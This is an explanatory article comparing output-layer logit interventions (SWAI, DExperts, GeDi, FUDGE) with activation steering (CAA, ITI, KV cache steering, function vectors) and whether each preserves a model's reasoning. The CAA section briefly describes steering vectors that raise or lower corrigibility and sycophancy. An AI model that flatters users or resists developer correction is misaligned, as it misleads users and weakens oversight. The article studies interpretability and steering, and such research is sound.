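# Do output-layer interventions preserve a language model's internal computation better than activation steering?

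## Two places to intervene in a language model

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token from them. People can change a trained model's behavior, for example to make it use simpler English or stop producing insults, by retraining it or rewording the prompt. They can also intervene in two places while the model runs. An output-layer intervention, or logit reweighting, changes the logits after the network has computed them, or changes the resulting probabilities. Activation steering changes the hidden states, the long vectors of numbers inside the network from which the logits are computed.

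Output-layer methods are thought to be less disruptive than steering. The argument is that they change only the final choice of word, while steering changes the computation that leads to it and so may damage reasoning and knowledge. If this is true, it matters in practice, because a developer who wants a tutoring program to use shorter words does not want it to get worse at fractions. Raj (2026) notes in *How Far Can You Steer?* that a steering intervention can change the target behaviour a great deal and still be unusable, because it may damage abilities that nobody meant to change. Any such unintended change is a side effect.

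Some commercial interfaces return scores for the most likely tokens, but normally only whoever runs the model can access its hidden states, so developers sometimes cannot use activation steering. A developer who runs the model can use either activation steering or output-layer interventions, and may choose between them by reputation. Few experiments compare the two directly, so it helps to know exactly where each one changes the computation.

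### One generation step

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, each vector is 4,096 numbers long. The vector at each position is the start of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It is the running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own.

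Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Each contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network that works on every position separately. Both blocks read from the stream and add their result back to it. With h for the vector at one position:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

No layer overwrites the vector. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers, unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

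Attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The match between query and key sets the weight of each position, and the head adds the weighted mix of values to the stream. This is how information about "France" can reach the last position, "is", where the model predicts the next token.

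After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W turns the vector at the last position into one logit per token (a normalisation step is left out here):

z = W h

The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summing over all tokens u

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. Adding δ to one token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by e^δ. The software then picks the most likely token or samples one at random according to the probabilities, often after excluding the least likely tokens. It appends the chosen token to the prefix, which is the prompt plus all tokens generated so far, and repeats the process.

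Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so adding a token at the end does not change the vectors before it. The software therefore stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a KV cache. On the next pass, it runs only the newest token through the layers, where attention reads the stored entries. So a change to the logits can influence later steps only through the token produced, while a change to the hidden states can also influence them through the cache.

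### Measuring the change in the output

Both families end up changing the next-token probabilities, and the usual measure of how much is the KL divergence. With P for the new distribution and Q for the original one:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "big" and "large", each with probability 0.5. Adding 1.5 to the logit of "big" multiplies its odds by e^1.5, about 4.5, so the probabilities become 0.82 and 0.18. The divergence is 0.82 × ln(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 × ln(0.18/0.5), or about 0.22. Identical distributions would give zero. If "big" had started at 0.01 and "large" at 0.99, the same bias would raise "big" only to about 0.04, and the divergence would be about 0.03. A fixed bias therefore has most of its effect where the model's original prediction was uncertain. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping P and Q in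 the first example gives 0.26.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, use this quantity to look for side effects. They compare a model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text with and without their intervention, and treat a low divergence as a sign that little else has changed. This measure is coarse because the sum is the same whether the probability moved to a harmless synonym or to a wrong digit.

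### Activation steering

In its plainest form, activation steering adds a fixed vector v to a hidden state, with a coefficient α for its strength:

h' = h + αv

Most of the craft lies in finding v. The best-known recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They start from two-option questions about a behaviour. One question, for instance, is whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang; consenting counts as corrigible, meaning open to correction by its developers. They run the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the corrigible answer at the end and once with the other letter, and record the residual stream at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

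v = (1/N) Σ (h with the target answer − h with the opposite answer)

The two texts in a pair differ by a single letter, so the subtraction should remove most of what relates to the question's topic. At run time, the method adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer, at every position after the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and got the largest effects around layer 13.

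The size of the effect depends on the behaviour. In the 13B version of the model, adding the corrigibility vector at α = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Larger coefficients made free-form answers worse, as rated by both GPT-4 and human readers, so Panickssery and colleagues kept the coefficients within a modest range.

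The vectors for different behaviours have different lengths, so Panickssery and colleagues rescale them to a common length before applying α. Raj still uses the same formula, with the same kind of rescaling within each layer. Even then, the relative size of the change at α = 1 differs between layers and models, because the typical length of the residual stream vector differs too.

Inference-time intervention (ITI), the method of Li and colleagues, does the same thing at selected attention heads. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 built around common misconceptions, and paired them with true and false answers. For each head they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two apart from the head's output alone. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3%. ITI picks the K heads with the most accurate probes and shifts the output of each along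 a "truthful" direction θ, by α times the standard deviation σ of the activations in that direction:

h' = h + Σ Q ( head output + ασθ ), summing over heads

Here Q is the matrix that maps a head's output into the residual stream, and θ is zero for the heads not chosen. Because Q is fixed, the extra term in any one layer is a constant vector, α times the sum of σQθ. ITI is therefore ordinary activation steering with v restricted to vectors that the chosen heads could have added to the residual stream. Li and colleagues hoped that leaving the other heads alone would make the method less intrusive. They still found that a higher α made answers more truthful but less helpful, and they leave the choice of α to the user.

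### Output-layer interventions

The corresponding formula for the output layer adds one number per token to the logits:

z' = z + b

Most entries of b can be zero, and an entry of minus infinity bans a token. In the simplest case, b is the same in every context, such as a fixed penalty on certain swear words. More elaborate methods compute a new b at every step.

DExperts gets it from two further language models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned an "expert" on inoffensive comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones, ran both on the same prefix as the main model, and set

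b = α (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

A token's score rises if the expert rates the token higher than the anti-expert does, and falls if the expert rates it lower. Before adding b, the method discards tokens outside the main model's own top candidates, so the experts cannot bring back an implausible word. With α = 2, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations by GPT-2 Large fell from 0.52 to 0.13. The method needs no access to the main model's internals. On a version of GPT-3 behind an interface that exposed only the top 100 log-probabilities, the same chance fell from 0.52 to 0.11.

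A classifier can supply b instead. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train one to predict, from an unfinished text, whether the finished text will have some attribute a, such as formality. By Bayes' rule,

p(next token | prefix, a) ∝ p(next token | prefix) × p(a | prefix and next token)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, so b is the classifier's log-probability. Yang and Klein say that a system translating Spanish into formal English must also preserve the meaning of the Spanish. If the classifier were perfect and scored the whole vocabulary, the result would be the model's own distribution, restricted to texts with the attribute. In practice, classifiers are approximate, and FUDGE scores only the top 200 candidates to save time.

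Scoring each candidate with an ordinary classifier is slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a small language model that can generate text with or without an attribute, depending on a code at the start. Two passes, one per code, give the probability of every next token under both conditions, and Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the text has the attribute. The term b is a weight times the logarithm of that probability. Taking the ratio of the two conditions also cancels out preferences they share. For example, a model fine-tuned on film reviews will favour words like "cinematic" under either code. GeDi also deletes some of the candidates that score badly on the attribute.

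With all these methods, the main model computes its logits for the current prefix the same way it would without them. The distinction between these methods and steering is less sharp than it looks from the formulas, because adding a vector after the last layer can be equivalent to changing the logits directly.

### The claim in the SWAI paper

In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) argue for intervening at the output layer. They write that activation steering "may degrade fluency or reasoning by perturbing internal representations", and propose SWAI, a logit method that leaves those representations unchanged.

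SWAI uses a table of token scores, which An and colleagues compute in advance from labelled texts, and needs no second model. For reading level, they used news articles in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions. A token's score for a level is its log-odds in texts of that level minus its log-odds in the other texts, calculated with smoothed counts and divided by the standard error. The division keeps rare tokens from scoring highly by chance. "People", "very" and "because" score highly for the elementary level, and "which" and "while" for the advanced level. The intermediate level is much less distinct. Its top token, "However", scores 3.0, compared with 13.7 for "people" at the elementary level.

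At each generation step, SWAI takes the 100 tokens with the highest logits and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 that score best for the target level, leaving all other logits unchanged. If the favoured and unfavoured halves start with equal total probability, the favoured half goes from 0.5 to about 0.82, by the same arithmetic as in the "big" and "large" example above. SWAI therefore nudges the model toward a broad set of tokens that were already plausible.

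An and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the output matched the target. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on reading level and politeness, each with three classes. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Method | Reading level: accuracy | Reading level: perplexity | Politeness: accuracy | Politeness: perplexity |
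|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.11% | 11.99 | 56.70% | 18.58 |
| GeDi | 38.96% | 11.88 | 22.08% | 51.97 |
| DExperts | 35.06% | 13.12 | 68.83% | 15.62 |
| SWAI | 84.53% | 8.88 | 77.20% | 25.92 |

The jump on reading level from 37.11% to 84.53% is large, but prompting was a weak baseline. An and colleagues used the base version of Llama, which lacks the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so a written request for an elementary rewrite could not be expected to do much. GeDi and DExperts also stayed close to the one-in-three rate of guessing, which suggests that neither was really working in this set-up. SWAI was the most fluent of the four methods on reading level but less fluent than prompting and DExperts on politeness.

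The score table itself does the steering. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among tokens, accuracy on the reading levels fell by 28 to 46 points. When they used the advanced-text table to aim for elementary text, accuracy on elementary text fell from 91.7% to 9.5%.

When they varied the bias, accuracy on reading level rose from 64.67% at 1.0 to a peak of 84.53% at 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and again at 2.5. They attribute the decline to a large bias overriding the model's own predictions and pushing it towards words that are typical of the level but fit the context less well, which reduces fluency and long-range coherence. If they are right, an output-layer intervention can have this side effect without directly changing any hidden state.

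The judge's instructions for reading level cover only style, so a nonsensical text can still score high. One sample output, an elementary text about the Amazon, includes the claim that rainforests do not exist only in Africa, followed by the claim that there are others "in other parts of Africa". A small base model may well make this error without any bias on its logits, and there is no unsteered version to compare, so we can't tell whether the bias caused it.

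The paper does not test the contrast it draws, because its baselines are prompting, GeDi and DExperts, and none of these is a form of activation steering. Neither the main text nor the appendices include a benchmark of knowledge or reasoning for any method. The paper therefore assumes, without testing it, that steering may degrade reasoning. The CAA paper, which An and colleagues cite for activation steering, includes its own check of general knowledge and reports mostly small losses.

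Early output-layer papers provide some evidence on fluency because they compared their methods with PPLM, which changes hidden states at each step using gradients from a classifier rather than a fixed vector. When Liu and colleagues steered negative and neutral prompts towards positive sentiment, the output-layer method DExperts produced more fluent text, with a perplexity of 46 against PPLM's 142. Yang and Klein found the reverse in a test on rhyming couplets, where PPLM scored 61 and the output-layer method FUDGE scored 71. However, PPLM produced no valid couplets, while FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. A method that barely changes the output will score as fluent for that reason alone, and perplexity does not measure whether an answer is correct.

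## What preserving a model's computation can mean

An and colleagues write that SWAI shifts a model's output without modifying its parameters or internal representations. Whether this is true depends on what "modifying" covers, and it does not settle whether the model will still get its sums right. "Preserved" can mean at least four things here:

- Fixed-prefix preservation: given the same prefix, the network computes the same hidden states with the intervention as without it.
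- Whole-answer preservation: the hidden states are the same throughout a generated answer, from the first token to the last.
- Output closeness: the probabilities of the model's possible outputs stay near the original ones, for example with a low KL divergence.
- Retained ability: the model does as well as before on tasks that nobody meant to change.

By design, output-layer interventions have fixed-prefix preservation and activation steering does not. But this kind of preservation does not guarantee retained ability, which is what most users care about, or either of the other two kinds.

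Suppose, for example, that an intervention sets every logit except that of "the" to minus infinity. The hidden states for any given prefix don't change, but the model writes "the" at every step. If "the" originally had a probability of 0.05 at one step, the KL divergence at that step is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats, so the output distribution is far from the original. The hidden states over the whole answer also differ from those of a normal answer, because the later steps process a string of "the" instead of a sentence.

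A model's ability can fall even when all its hidden states stay the same. Suppose a developer bans the token "B" and then gives the model a test with four options per question, where the model answers with a single letter. The network computes the same hidden states as before for every question, but the model can never answer B. If its correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters, a model that used to score 80% now scores 60%, plus any questions it used to get wrong and now gets right by luck.

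Conversely, steering can change a hidden state without doing any harm. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds vectors to the hidden state just before the unembedding matrix W. They point out that if every entry of Wu is the same number, adding the vector u shifts all logits equally and leaves every probability unchanged.

### The argument for output-layer methods

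Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. An output-layer intervention runs after the forward pass.
2. So it changes no hidden state.
3. So the model's computation is intact.
4. So the model's reasoning and knowledge are intact.

The starting point is true by definition. The claim that no hidden state changes is true for one forward pass on a given prefix, but a long answer takes hundreds of passes, and the token chosen in each one becomes input to all the later ones. With f for the network and y for the generated tokens, the hidden states at step t are

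h(t) = f( prompt, y(1), …, y(t−1) )

An output-layer intervention leaves f unchanged but can change its input tokens, whereas activation steering changes f itself. If an output-layer intervention changes even one token, the hidden states from the next step on generally differ from those the model would otherwise have had.

"Computation" can reasonably mean f, which an output-layer intervention leaves intact. But that meaning makes the last step of the argument much weaker, because a misleading prompt also leaves f intact. If a user tells a model that 12 + 7 is 20 and asks it to continue from there, no one would expect the model's answer to be safe just because its weights and layers are working normally. An output-layer intervention likewise changes words in the text while the model is still writing it.

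A model's knowledge can also be present in its hidden states without reaching the text. In the test with the banned letter, a probe might well find the correct answer inside the network, but the user sees only the wrong letter.

### A wrong sum

Suppose a model is working on a word problem in which a baker has 12 rolls, bakes 7 more and sells 5. It has written "12 + 7 =", and the logits for the next token are 4.0 for "19" and 3.0 for "20", with all other tokens negligible. The probability of "19" is

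e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^3.0) = 0.73

Now an output-layer intervention adds 1.5 to the logit of "20", perhaps because round numbers are more common in the style it aims for. The probability of "19" becomes

e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^4.5) = 0.38

The hidden states at this step are unchanged, but the model now writes "20" 62% of the time. When it does, the next step uses the wrong sum, most likely as "20 − 5 = 15". If the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling, the alteration changes the sum from "19" to "20" every time.

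Even without the bias, this model would have written "20" 27% of the time. The same bias affects a more confident model less. With logits of 8.0 for "19" and 3.0 for "20", it lowers the probability of "19" from 0.993 to 0.971. But if the bias favours the wrong number in each of twenty such sums, the chance of getting them all right falls from 87% to 55%.

Such a bad case would rarely occur in a real intervention. SWAI adds its bias to half of the top 100 candidates, so the relative odds of "19" and "20" change only if exactly one of them receives the bias. But which one receives it can be arbitrary. On the reading-level task, between 14% and 19% of the tokens that received the bias had no entry in An and colleagues' score table, so the method favoured them without evidence that they suited the target level.

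### Divergence over a whole answer

The KL divergence at a single step does not capture what happens afterwards. For that, one needs the divergence between whole answers. Let P(y) be the probability that the altered model writes the answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the original model does. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

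ln( P(y) / Q(y) ) = Σ ln( P(y(t) | prefix) / Q(y(t) | prefix) ), summing over steps t

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over answers that the altered model writes. Take one term of the sum and hold its prefix fixed. Averaging over the next token gives the ordinary KL divergence at that step. What remains is to average over the prefixes, and these also come from the altered model:

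KL(P‖Q) = Σ average over prefixes from P of KL( P(next token | prefix) ‖ Q(next token | prefix) )

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and the result depends on which model wrote the prefixes. In the baker example, the divergence at the biased step is 0.27. Suppose the bias stays on, and the divergence at the next step is 0.05 after "19" but 0.40 after "20", because the model is less certain after a wrong sum. The altered model writes "20" 62% of the time, so the second step contributes 0.38 × 0.05 + 0.62 × 0.40, or about 0.27. With prefixes from the original model, it would seem to contribute only 0.14. Li and colleagues checked their steering method on ordinary web text, so their prefixes came from neither model. Their check therefore cannot measure how far the altered model drifts once it reads its own output, and the same check on an output-layer method would have the same limit.

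Entesari and colleagues work out when this drift matters. They split the effect that a vector at one position has on the total divergence into a direct part, through the current token's probabilities, and an indirect part, through the prefixes that later steps receive. The indirect part shrinks faster than the direct part as the vectors get smaller, so their method ignores the indirect part. This is justified for weak interventions on fixed-length answers, but they say it gives no guarantee for strong interventions.

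Even the total divergence does not measure whether a change is harmful. If the bias acts only on the sum and then switches off, the altered and original models have identical probabilities for any later prefix, so every later term is zero. The total is therefore 0.27, even if the wrong sum ruins the rest of the solution. The total would be the same if the two tokens had been "big" and "large" and the choice had made no difference.

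A low total divergence does limit the damage. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, such as a correct final answer, can change by at most √(KL/2). For a divergence of 0.27, the limit is 37 percentage points. If the model never recovers from a wrong sum and makes no other mistakes, the actual loss is 35 points, close to the limit. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one point would require a divergence of at most 0.0002 over the whole answer. An average of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens adds up to 2, which is too high for the inequality to guarantee anything. Keeping the outputs close can therefore guarantee in principle that the model retains its ability, but only for interventions so weak that they would hardly be useful on long answers.

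### How an effect persists

An output-layer intervention affects later steps only through the chosen tokens. If the altered model writes the same text as the original would have, the internal computation at later steps is therefore the same, including the KV cache.

Steering can also affect later computation without changing the text, because the layers after the added vector compute their keys and values from the altered residual stream. Suppose someone steers the model at "=" and it still writes "19". The text is unchanged, but the cached keys and values for "=" are different, and later tokens attend to them even if the steering stops.

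*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a change to the cache alone can affect the whole answer, and that the effect need not be harmful. The method processes the prompt normally, edits the stored keys and values once at a single position, and then lets the model generate its answer without further changes. The edit comes from the average difference between prompts whose worked examples include reasoning steps and prompts whose examples give only the answers. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 74.3% to 79.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but lowered it slightly, from 68.5% to 67.2%, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

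Belitsky and colleagues argue that ordinary activation steering is riskier because it adds the vector at every step, and the changes can build up across layers and tokens. Their accuracy figures give this only limited support, since the same model scored 74.2% on ARC-Challenge and 68.4% on GSM8K with ordinary steering, almost exactly as it did without any. They did not test an output-layer method, so their results do not show whether such methods do less damage than activation steering.

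Output-layer interventions are also easier to undo than steering. A developer can undo an output-layer intervention by switching off the bias and deleting the affected tokens. Undoing steering also requires recomputing the cache by running the remaining text through the unsteered network. This takes little compute for a short text, but a developer could forget to do it.

### Recovering the original distribution

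One advantage of output-layer methods is that the software has the original logits before it adds the bias. At every step, these logits give the unaltered model's exact predictions from the current prefix, and the software can compute the divergence at that step with almost no extra work. In the baker example, a program could detect that the bias is about to change the model's top-ranked answer and leave the bias out. This is a form of gating, which means applying an intervention only where it seems to be needed. Getting the same information under steering requires a second, unsteered pass with its own cache.

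The advantage is limited because the recovered distribution is the original model's prediction for the current prefix, including any tokens the intervention has already changed. If the intervention has produced "12 + 7 = 20", the distribution shows how the unaltered model would continue from the wrong sum, but not what it would have written without the error.

### Can the model correct a bad token?

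The defender can also reply that an intact network can detect a bad token and correct it. The question "12 + 7" is still in the prefix, and its cached keys and values are unchanged, so the model has the information needed to recompute the sum.

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one way this could work. The experimenters showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced its reply to be a random word. When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically answered that it was an accident. When they also added a vector for the forced word to the model's activations on the earlier sentence, the model became more likely to say it had meant the word. Adding the vector after the forced word did not have a similar effect.

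So the model's judgment depended partly on activations from before the forced word, which an output-layer intervention does not change. Steering towards a concept might make such errors harder to notice, because it can make a word more likely and also change the earlier activations that would otherwise mark the word as unintended. This is only an inference, because the experiment did not compare steering with output-layer interventions, and the model disowned the word when asked about it, not unprompted while writing.

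Several recent experiments test recovery more directly by inserting an error into a solution and letting the model continue. The results here come from runs without a logit bias or steering vector, so they measure only what happens once a wrong token is in the prefix. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error, and the first model then finished the solution. In *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), models completed partial solutions, some correct and some with a wrong calculation. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K problems for some of the models.

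| Experiment | Model | Without the error | With the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Silver and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Silver and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | GPT 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
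| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The defender's reply is therefore quite good for strong models but poor for many small ones. One of Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples is much like the baker problem. The partial solution contained "42 + 14 = 54" instead of 56, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 without comment and answered 27 instead of 28. When the partial solution to another problem contained a wrong subtraction, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and redid the calculation.

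Recovery also depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a model's correct solutions and counted how often the model then reached a wrong answer. For Gemma 2 9B, this happened in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The last figure is probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. On multi-step arithmetic from the same collection, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained for reasoning, went wrong less often on BIG-Bench Hard, in 16.8% of cases.

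The 3.9% is hard to reconcile with Silver and colleagues' result for the larger Gemma 2 27B, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.8% to 12.1%. Differences in set-up probably explain part of the gap. Jia and Mu kept only problems that the model had already solved, and the model often reached the right answer without using the altered step. Silver and colleagues changed the meaning of a key phrase in some problems, for example from "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", which may be harder to recover from than a wrong number. Recovery rates from one set-up are therefore hard to apply to another, let alone to errors caused by a logit bias.

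Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than those an output-layer intervention would cause. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using wrong continuations that have high probability under the model. A moderate logit bias tends to produce that kind of error, since it mostly changes which of the already plausible tokens is chosen.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to this case in *Cliff Tokens* because they study single tokens that the models chose themselves. They generated 64 continuations from each position in a solution to estimate the chance of a correct final answer. A cliff token is one where this chance drops by more than 10 points plus a margin for sampling noise. In one solution, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a second 7 instead of a 3 while factorising 1,092, and most continuations from that point failed.

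They then took incorrect solutions that contained a cliff token and generated new continuations from just before it and just after it. On GSM1K, a set of problems similar to GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 60% of the time from before the token and 23% of the time from after it. The network was the same in both cases, so one token accounts for the whole difference. Ko and colleagues picked out these tokens because they did the most damage, and a typical change of wording would matter much less. Across all the models and benchmarks, 32.4% of the solutions with at least one cliff token still ended in a correct answer.

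For Llama 3.1 8B, 52.8% of cliff tokens were chosen when the model was uncertain and were not its most likely choice, compared with 4.8% of all tokens. An output-layer intervention works by making such choices more common, but whether it makes harmful ones more common depends on which tokens it favours.

When a model fails to recover from an error, it may be able to repair the error but not have noticed it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four open models state their confidence after each step of a maths solution. Their average confidence at the first wrong step was still between 95% and almost 100%. When Theron replaced the stated confidence at that step with 10% and let the models continue, they corrected the error more often than when it was set to 95%, by between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points depending on the model. The highest correction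 rate, reached with an added instruction to rethink, was 38.5%. But inserting 10% after a correct step made the models abandon good reasoning and reduced accuracy by up to 22.8 percentage points.

The models made these mistakes themselves, and may be less likely to detect them than a token forced against their prediction. A developer using an output-layer method could at least detect a forced token from the original logits, and mark or undo it without relying on the model. If the bias stays on while the model continues, it could also interfere with the correction. Silver and colleagues found that models often begin a correction with words such as "Wait" or "However". A bias towards a particular style may make these words less likely.

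## How activation steering changes later computation

Activation steering changes hidden states, which can either redirect later computation or disrupt it. In the baker problem, suppose someone edits the hidden state at "19" so that later layers treat the number as 20. If the model then writes "20 − 5 = 15", its answer is wrong, but it has subtracted correctly from the edited value, so the edit has redirected the computation. If it writes "20 − 5 = 7" or nonsense, the edit has disrupted the subtraction itself. Critics say that steering makes later layers work from damaged input, and "corruption" is a reasonable description of this second case.

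### Editing a value that the model computes from

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) introduces a task in which these two results are easy to tell apart. The model reads a starting state and a series of moves, and writes the new state after each move. A state consists of a cell on a two-by-two grid and one extra bit. The final cell depends only on which moves occurred, but the extra bit also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it. The rules come in two versions, taken from the groups Q8 and D8. Making the move T twice restores the starting state in D8, but in Q8 it restores the starting cell and flips the bit.

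Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 28 layers, to write out every intermediate state. They then edited the residual stream at layer 12, at the token that shows the current bit. With μ(s) for the average hidden state at that token when the current state is s, the edit was

h' = h + Π( μ(s with the bit flipped) − μ(s) )

Here Π keeps only a 16-dimensional part, chosen to separate the two values of the bit, of the 3,584-dimensional vector. This is activation steering with a difference of averages, as in CAA, but at a single token and with a vector that depends on the current state. The intervention did not change the text, which still showed the original bit.

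In cases where the rules give opposite next bits for the edited and original states, the model wrote the bit that follows from the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. With control edits of the same rank, in random directions or in directions outside the chosen 16, it did so only about 2% of the time.

An edit could also produce this result by pushing the model towards one bit regardless of the calculation. To check, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and swapped the upcoming move for one that requires the opposite bit. A fixed push would produce the same answer after both moves. Instead, the model's answers changed with the move, matching the actual move more often than the alternative by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8. The researchers also pasted in a hidden state from another run, in which the next move had led to the opposite bit. The model followed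 the current move rather than copying that outcome 80% of the time in Q8 and 90% in D8.

A model can continue to compute correctly after a steering edit. The result also held in Mistral 7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%. When the Qwen model wrote the whole series of states itself, and was correct up to the edit, its final answer followed the edited state 72% of the time in Q8 and 85% in D8.

The resulting error is much like the one a logit bias causes by turning "19" into "20", since in both cases the model continues correctly from a wrong value. But a logit bias leaves the wrong value in the text, where a reader or the model may notice it, while after this edit the text still shows the right value.

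The edit worked only because of the special training. When the same edit was made in the original Qwen model, or in a version trained to give only final answers, the next bit was no more accurate than chance. The experiment shows that steering can leave later computation working, but not that ordinary steering does so in models without special training.

### A push much larger than natural changes

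Shih and colleagues got a very different result with function vectors, an established kind of steering vector that makes a model perform a task such as translation. To build one, they gave the model prompts with ten worked examples and a query, found the attention heads whose outputs contributed most to the right answer, and averaged those outputs over 45 prompts. They then shuffled the answers among the examples in some prompts, so that "dog" might go with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". Adding the function vector at the last token of such a prompt makes the model more likely to translate the query correctly.

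Shih and colleagues tested whether the vector restores the hidden state that correct examples would have produced. If it does, copying that state from the correct prompt into the shuffled one should also work. The vector should also be effective at its natural size, which is the size of the difference between the two states. They checked both predictions on 64 new prompts per model. Qwen2.5-7B's task was to change present-tense verbs to the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B's was to translate English into Spanish.

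They measured how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. For comparison, they also copied in the correct prompt's hidden states at the last token after every remaining layer, which made both models prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts. The table gives each intervention's gain as a share of the gain from this copying.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
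|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its effective strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Correct prompt's hidden state, copied at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

Both predictions failed. The effective vectors had lengths of 210.8 in Qwen and 20.2 in Llama, which are 77 and 26 times the median changes that correct examples produce (2.74 and 0.78). Vectors of that natural size had almost no effect.

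The model's own version of the state did not work, so the vector is better understood as a strong push from outside that later layers respond to than as a state the model normally uses. Shih and colleagues found further support for this by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting it again at a later one. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, from around layer 22 of 28 in Qwen and layer 18 of 32 in Llama. The effect should have survived earlier subtraction too if the layers in between had already converted the push into an independent representation of the task.

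The push isn't a general signal for "the correct answer" either. The researchers had the models answer with arbitrary labels, then swapped which label stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%, but the vector's effect did not switch with the labels. The vector's direction mattered more in Llama, where only the right vector had a clear effect, than in Qwen, where another task's vector worked just as well.

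Two steering methods can produce similar outputs in the same model through different internal changes. On the Q8 task, a function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the edit described above. But the function vector changed the hidden state more than twice as much as the edit did, and only 6% to 13% of that change, measured by squared length, lay in the 16 dimensions the edit used.

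Function vectors improved the answers in these tests, and Shih and colleagues did not measure what happened to other abilities, so the results don't show that function vectors damage a model. They also tested only two combinations of model and task, both chosen because steering worked well there. The natural task state could be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case copying it at one place would fail even though the model uses it. The ratios of 77 and 26 shouldn't be applied to CAA. Before rescaling, a CAA vector is an average of natural differences, so at α = 1 its length can't exceed their average length.

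### Hidden states that no prompt produces

A more general objection is that steering puts a model into states it would never reach by itself. This is true in a strict sense. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no hidden state that any prompt produces. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. The hidden states they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them almost never lands exactly on another. The proof covers vectors built from differences of averages, for models with smooth activation functions and typical random initial weights.

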